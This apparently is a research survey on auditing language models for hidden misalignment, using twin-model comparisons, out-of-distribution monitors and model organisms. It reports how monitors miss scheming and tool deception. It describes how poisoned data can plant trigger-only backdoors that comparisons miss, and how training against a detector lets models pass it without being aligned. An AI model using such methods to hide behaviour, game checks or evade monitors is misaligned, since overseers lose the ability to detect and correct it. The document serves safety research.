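Another way to separate the two readings is to measure unusualness directly and see how well it detects harm. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, MOOD, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour held out of its training data.

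They also added two detectors that learn only what safe training conversations look like. One measures a conversation's perplexity under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other computes the Mahalanobis distance

distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where a is the new conversation's activation vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations for safe conversations. A deviation counts for more in a direction where safe conversations vary little. The final score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the unusualness score. Feng and colleagues made this multiple as large as they could without missing more unsafe conversations of the familiar kind.

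The table gives the percentage flagged with Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Conversations | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Deception about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 |
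| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| **Average of the seven** | 31.3 | 39.2 |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0 | 97.8 |

Measuring unusualness helps to catch harm, but the combined monitor also flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili. Almost all of these false alarms came from the Mahalanobis distance, since the guard model with only the perplexity detector added flagged 10.9%. The problem was easy to reduce once someone knew about it. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference examples cut the share flagged by the guard model with the Mahalanobis detector from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as much misbehaviour as before.

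The average gain of about eight points may overstate the practical benefit, because every kind of misbehaviour in the benchmark is unusual by design, but only one set of harmless conversations is unusual. A harmless request written in the convoluted style of a jailbreak might set off the detectors just as often as a real jailbreak. On insecure code and deception about tools, the detectors fail in the opposite way, by missing misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues explain that a few odd tokens have little effect on a perplexity averaged over a whole conversation. Averaging a log-likelihood ratio dilutes them in the same way.

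### A harmful request or a harmful answer?

A score can track a different kind of harm from the one it is meant to measure. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, studied a classifier that uses a model's attention pattern before it answers to predict whether the prompt is harmful. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, wrote each in two versions, one plain and one inside a jailbreak, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer them all.

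On the plain requests, the score separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.936. Inside jailbreaks, the AUROC fell to 0.803, even though the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5% to 27%.

Among the 100 harmful requests inside jailbreaks, the score was usually lower for attacks that succeeded than for those that failed (AUROC 0.220). A filter set to block about 5% of harmless requests blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. The filter prevented some harm, but it mostly blocked attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

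The reversal doesn't hold for every model. With each model's own version of the score, the AUROC was 0.470 for Mistral, close to chance, and 0.078 for Qwen, which had only ten successful attacks. The outcome labels came from judge models that often disagreed, but on Llama a second judge that counted only 14 of the 27 successes gave the same AUROC of 0.220. A classifier trained on the outcomes reached 0.930, so the information needed to predict success was available inside the model, and the first classifier did poorly because it had learned to predict something else.

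For a similar reason, Li and colleagues separated prompts from answers when they tested jailbreak detection. Researchers who validate a log-likelihood ratio on harmful and harmless requests still have to check whether it identifies harmful answers.

Luo and colleagues also tested for distribution shift by rewriting prompts in simple encodings, such as replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the score still seemed to work, with AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.89. But a statistic that measures how varied a prompt's characters are, without using a language model, had an AUROC of at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts as well, the score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, because it had been detecting the encoding.

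### Six tests for a twin-based score

Researchers can apply the same checks to any score based on twins. They first need to decide what the score should detect, such as harmful requests, harmful answers or training examples that weaken a model's safety, and label the test text accordingly. The table shows the expected result of each check if the score measures harm, and if it measures only distribution shift.

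| Test | If the score measures harm | If it measures only distribution shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a matched clean twin | Harmful text still scores higher than harmless text | Most of the gap disappears |
| Try a second harmful domain | Harmful text scores higher there too | Harmful and harmless text score about the same |
| Score unusual harmless text | Scores stay low | Scores rise if the text resembles the corrupted twin's data more than the clean twin's |
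| Score familiar-looking harmful text | Scores stay high | Scores fall to the level of harmless text |
| Retrain both twins with new seeds | The gap persists, and two clean copies hardly differ | The same, if the two datasets differ consistently |
| Intervene on the difference | Harmful behaviour changes while style and ability stay the same | Style or topic changes but harmful behaviour remains |

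A matched clean twin should ideally be trained on the same prompts as the corrupted one. Researchers should report the score before and after switching to the matched twin, because the result will often lie between the two extremes, as it did in Nadaf's experiment.

Twins corrupted in one domain could be tested in a second. For example, twins corrupted with medical advice could score pairs of secure and insecure programs. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the corruption may not have spread beyond medicine. A judge should first confirm that the corrupted twin misbehaves in the second domain.

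Unusual harmless text, such as Swahili, is a good first test, but a more demanding one applies the same change to harmful and harmless text, as Luo and colleagues did with their encodings. Otherwise, the change alone can distinguish the two sets. The harmless set should also include text in the style of the corrupted twin's training data, because a rare language may be equally unfamiliar to both twins and leave the ratio unchanged.

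To test whether the signal detects harm in familiar-looking text, researchers can rewrite harmful answers to match the clean copy's usual format, length, tone and disclaimers while keeping the dangerous content. They should also check the scores of individual tokens, in case the average hides a single dangerous sentence.

Retraining with new random seeds can rule out chance as the explanation for a difference between the corrupted and clean copies. It can't separate harm from a consistent difference in the data, since both would persist across seeds. The baseline is the difference between two clean copies trained on the same data. It can be far from zero, since the three copies trained on Alpaca differed widely in how often they complied with harmful requests.

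**Causal intervention.** Researchers can test whether the directions that separate the corrupted and clean copies affect harmful behaviour by removing them from the corrupted copy's activations or adding them to the clean copy's. The control should use the same number of random directions, and these should account for as much of the model's activity as the real ones. After the intervention, the model should still write coherently and keep its other abilities, including portraying a bad character when a user asks for fiction. A successful intervention validates only the directions, so if the score comes from log-probabilities, researchers also need to check that removing the directions changes the score.

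## Do results on artificial twins carry over to real models?

Passing all six tests would show that a score works on the twins used in them. Researchers usually make such twins by briefly training one bad behaviour into a finished model. A commercial model goes through many stages of training, and any bad behaviour it picks up may develop gradually, along with thousands of harmless changes. A detector that does well on artificial twins may depend on traces that only the brief training leaves.

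### One behaviour, many recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms for *The Model Organism Lottery*, starting from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. In most recipes, they trained a finished model further on example conversations, invented documents, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a more realistic recipe, they added the quirk to the data for OLMo's original preference training and reran that stage.

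The researchers also trained 96 "students". Each was a clean model from one family that learned from answers written by a model that had the quirk and came from the other family.

A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on prompts unrelated to the quirk. The table gives the average share of attempts in which an investigator that did not know the quirk identified it from the oracle's answers.

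| How the organism was made | Quirk identified |
| --- | --- |
| Trained directly, average of all recipes | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, quirk built into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a teacher given extra preference training | 6.0% |

The same tool can therefore look fairly good or nearly useless on models that behave alike. The easiest recipe to read varied with the quirk and the model family. Luck explains little of the difference between recipes, because shuffling the training data changed the results much less than switching recipes did. The researchers checked this only for the cake facts.

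Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which are in the teacher's usual style. If the researchers are right, some of these tools' success came from distribution shift. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace that the Activation Difference Lens relies on, but it did not reliably make the quirks harder to find. The oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four.

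### How damage can pass for a safety signal

Suppose a copy has learned nothing harmful and only become sloppy. At each step it follows the clean model 95% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from 50,000 tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the clean model, its probability drops to about 0.475 in the copy, a log ratio of −0.05. If it has a probability of one in ten million, that rises to about 1.1 in a million, a log ratio of 2.4.

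Ten of these rare tokens score 24, while a hundred ordinary ones score −5. A detector built from this pair of models would flag the gibberish in some automated jailbreaks and could do well in a test of jailbreak detection, but it would also flag harmless text with many typos, such as a badly mistyped recipe.

Existing model organisms show side effects. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) compared several public sets of them with their original models. Most did well on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably and had higher perplexity on web text. Almost all also had lower preference coherence, a measure of how consistently a model chooses between outcomes.

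Commenters on the post dispute how serious this is. High perplexity on web text isn't necessarily a fault in a chat model, and a model trained to be poetic may follow precise instructions less well by design. But whether a change counts as damage hardly matters for a score based on twins, because any difference between the copies affects the ratio.

Some organisms also repeat their training data. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from Qwen versions of the document-trained AuditBench models, and 15.2% mentioned the fictional assistant or its fictional maker. In a sample of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. Roughly 3% of all completions therefore revealed the hidden behaviour when the prompt had nothing to do with it. The developers of perplexity differencing, who replied to Arcadia's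 post, warn that a future deceptive model would not leak like this, so success on leaky organisms may overstate how well a tool works.

The method used to remove a model's safety training also matters. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared fine-tuning on data that included some harmful examples to editing the weights directly. Both methods made all six models refuse less, but fine-tuning reduced general helpfulness by 13.4% on average, and the edit by only 2.2%. When the models summarised council meetings, fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by 41 percentage points, while the edit slightly lowered it. A twin fine-tuned this way would probably favour invented facts as well as harmful answers. Halloran tried only one fine-tuning recipe, and a gentler one might do less damage.

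Damage can also make a behaviour harder to detect. Wang and colleagues compared two model organisms with false beliefs about cakes. Both showed the target behaviour 71% of the time, but one chatted normally while the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens, which translates activations into the tokens they favour, produced words related to the false beliefs more often in the one that chatted normally. Across 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection, the lens worked better on those with higher MMLU scores (rank correlation 0.76) and better chat ability (0.61).

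This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues also planted racial and gender biases in models that answered medical questions. A similar tool detected more of the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models with better chat ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that researchers can't correct for damage by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

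It is better to limit the damage in the first place. Wang and colleagues recommend training on preference pairs and then moving the weights part of the way back:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × corrupted weights

In one model with an age bias, biased answers stayed about as common until q fell to 0.8, while the model's general abilities moved back towards the original's. The researchers advise against mixing in general chat data without a good reason, because doing so gave the models' reasoning a recognisable style. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of reasoning traces contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

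Another control would be a copy damaged by harmless training until its chat ability and web-text perplexity match the corrupted twin's. If replacing the corrupted twin with this copy gives similar scores, the detector is measuring damage.

### When the reference is the odd one out

A suspect can also look abnormal because something is wrong with the reference. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 chat model with a reference built from its base model, and questions on politically sensitive topics in China stood out. Suppose instead that the reference censors these topics and the suspect answers normally. The distance between their activations would be the same, so the auditor would flag the normal model. If both models censor in the same way, the comparison shows no difference and the suspect looks clean. The sign of a log-likelihood ratio shows which model assigns a text higher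 probability, but the auditor still has to work out which model is abnormal.

Using reference models from several families seems an obvious remedy. The table shows what would happen with five references, assuming for simplicity that a comparison raises an alarm exactly when one model censors and the other doesn't.

| Suspect | References that censor | Comparisons that raise an alarm | Rule: flag if any does | Rule: flag if most do |
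| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | False alarm | Correct |
| Normal | 3 | 3 | False alarm | False alarm |
| Censors | 0 | 5 | Correct | Correct |
| Censors | 2 | 3 | Correct | Correct |
| Censors | 3 | 2 | Correct | Missed |
| Censors | 5 | 0 | Missed | Missed |

Requiring most comparisons to agree removes the false alarm caused by a single odd reference. But it also misses a censoring suspect when three of the five references censor too, because only the two normal references raise an alarm. The number of alarms alone doesn't show whether the suspect censors. Three alarms could come from a normal suspect with three censoring references or from a censoring suspect with two censoring references, so someone has to read the models' answers to find out which.

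No voting rule can reveal a behaviour that every model shares. A behaviour that a base model learns in pretraining can pass to every model fine-tuned from it, and models from different companies may share a behaviour if they were trained on the same web pages. A reference model closely related to the suspect gives a cleaner comparison, but it is more likely to have inherited the same fault.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method has another risk because it trains the reference model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. If the bad behaviour also affects the suspect's activations on those prompts, the reference learns that effect and the difference between the two models disappears. The researchers therefore limit their claims to behaviours with a narrow trigger.

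Szablewski and colleagues' strongest results generally required a reference model, but they point out that many frontier models have no natural counterpart. A developer can use earlier snapshots of its own model, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but outside auditors rarely have access to them.

### Behaviour that stays in its context

Several of the earlier methods depend on a hidden behaviour leaking into ordinary text, and perplexity differencing failed on deliberate underperformance, which hardly leaks. Emergent misalignment can also appear only in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a question described the user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a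 road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

Training GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat had a larger effect. At most 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python strings. An auditor who compared this model with the original on everyday questions would probably conclude that the training had been safe.

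Harmless data can even create such a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, if the model started out identical to the one that wrote the data.

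A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so extra training doesn't explain the result.

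The effect also occurs with visible bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues took examples from School of Reward Hacks and added an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model's rate of misaligned answers to general questions under the same instruction rose from 4.3% to 6.7%. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%, although the model had seen only a fifth as many hacks. This second model's rate under the ordinary instruction was 4.5%, so a standard test would have missed the change.

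Their explanation is that the contrast tells the model what to associate with the trait. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the German could belong to either. Training tends to link it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that appears with the trigger is

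1 / (1 + c / n_p + c / (a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula doesn't explain why Gemma 3 learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

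Researchers could judge a batch of training data by training a copy of the model on it and comparing that copy with a clean one. Here the comparison would show almost no difference, even though the same batch creates a backdoor when it is part of a larger dataset. The clean data that strengthened the backdoor most had the same task and format as the corrupted data but no bad behaviour, which is also what a matched clean twin needs. These data are safe in a separate clean twin, but adding them to the corrupted twin's data to make it more realistic may produce a model that misbehaves only when the trigger is present.

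Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in every setting tested. Developers could try removing similar clues to each example's source, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested this as a defence. Their language experiments used two small models and deliberately poisoned data, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs by accident.

### Larger models and the cost of a second one

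There is little evidence on very large models. AuditBench used a model with 70 billion parameters, but all the suspects that Haselhorst and colleagues tested had 7 to 9 billion, and none reasoned at length before answering. A larger model might spread a hidden behaviour over more layers, or it might separate that behaviour more cleanly from everything else. Nobody has measured how the gap between twins changes with model size.

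Running two models takes more compute and memory than running one, but not always twice as much. A model can score all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one at a time, and LoRA twins can share most of their weights. Steering takes more compute than scoring because both twins must process each new token as it is generated. Smaller twins reduce this load, but they may not be able to interpret everything a larger model generates.

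Haselhorst and colleagues' method also requires training a new reference model for each suspect model, which takes about as much computation as a short round of instruction training. This is manageable before a major release, but the computation would add up for a public site that receives new models every day.

### Checking a model and training against the check

Once a detector works, a developer might be tempted to train the model to pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) explains why this may destroy the detector's value. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 finished models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones would pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another method, a model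 that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

If the developer makes passing the test part of the training objective, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably produce that change. Nearly every model then passes, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

A twin-based score could be especially easy to evade if it mostly reflects style or format, because a model can then lower it by changing its style while keeping the harmful content. Evasion is harder if it interferes with the behaviour itself, as in the preliminary test where hiding a backdoor from a reference also made the backdoor unreliable.

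Checking finished models has limits too. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass a test, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%. Passing is also weaker evidence after repeated attempts. If all of a developer's methods produce misaligned models, each with a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88%. The calculation that gave 50% assumes that some methods work, and one commenter on the essay expects their successes to be correlated, so that either many work or almost none do.

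*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to such a sharp division between training and checking. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of good behaviour, and the paper argues that some signs are better used in training and others held back. Beigi and colleagues' success in training against an auditor that kept learning supports part of this argument. A developer who trains against one twin-based score would still need a different check, kept out of training, to tell whether the model had improved or had only learned to score well.

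### What a cheap first check is worth

If a comparison finds nothing, the model may be clean, the reference may have the same fault, or the behaviour may appear only in a context nobody tested. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore warn that a clean result does not prove that the behaviour is absent. The reply is that the comparison can still be useful as a first check if it takes few resources and someone investigates what it flags.

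Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden bad behaviour, and a check flags 40% of them along with 2% of the other models. Auditors who investigate only the 39 flagged models will find 20 bad ones, whereas a random sample of 39 would contain about two. The absence of a flag is much less informative, since it lowers the chance that a model is bad only from 5% to 3.1%.

Researchers measure detection rates like the 40% in this example on model organisms. If the signal is weaker in real models and the check catches only 5% of the bad ones, about 12% of alarms would be correct instead of 51%. Investigating alarms would still find bad models at more than twice the rate of random sampling. A model that raised no alarm would have a 4.9% chance of being bad, almost the same as before the check.
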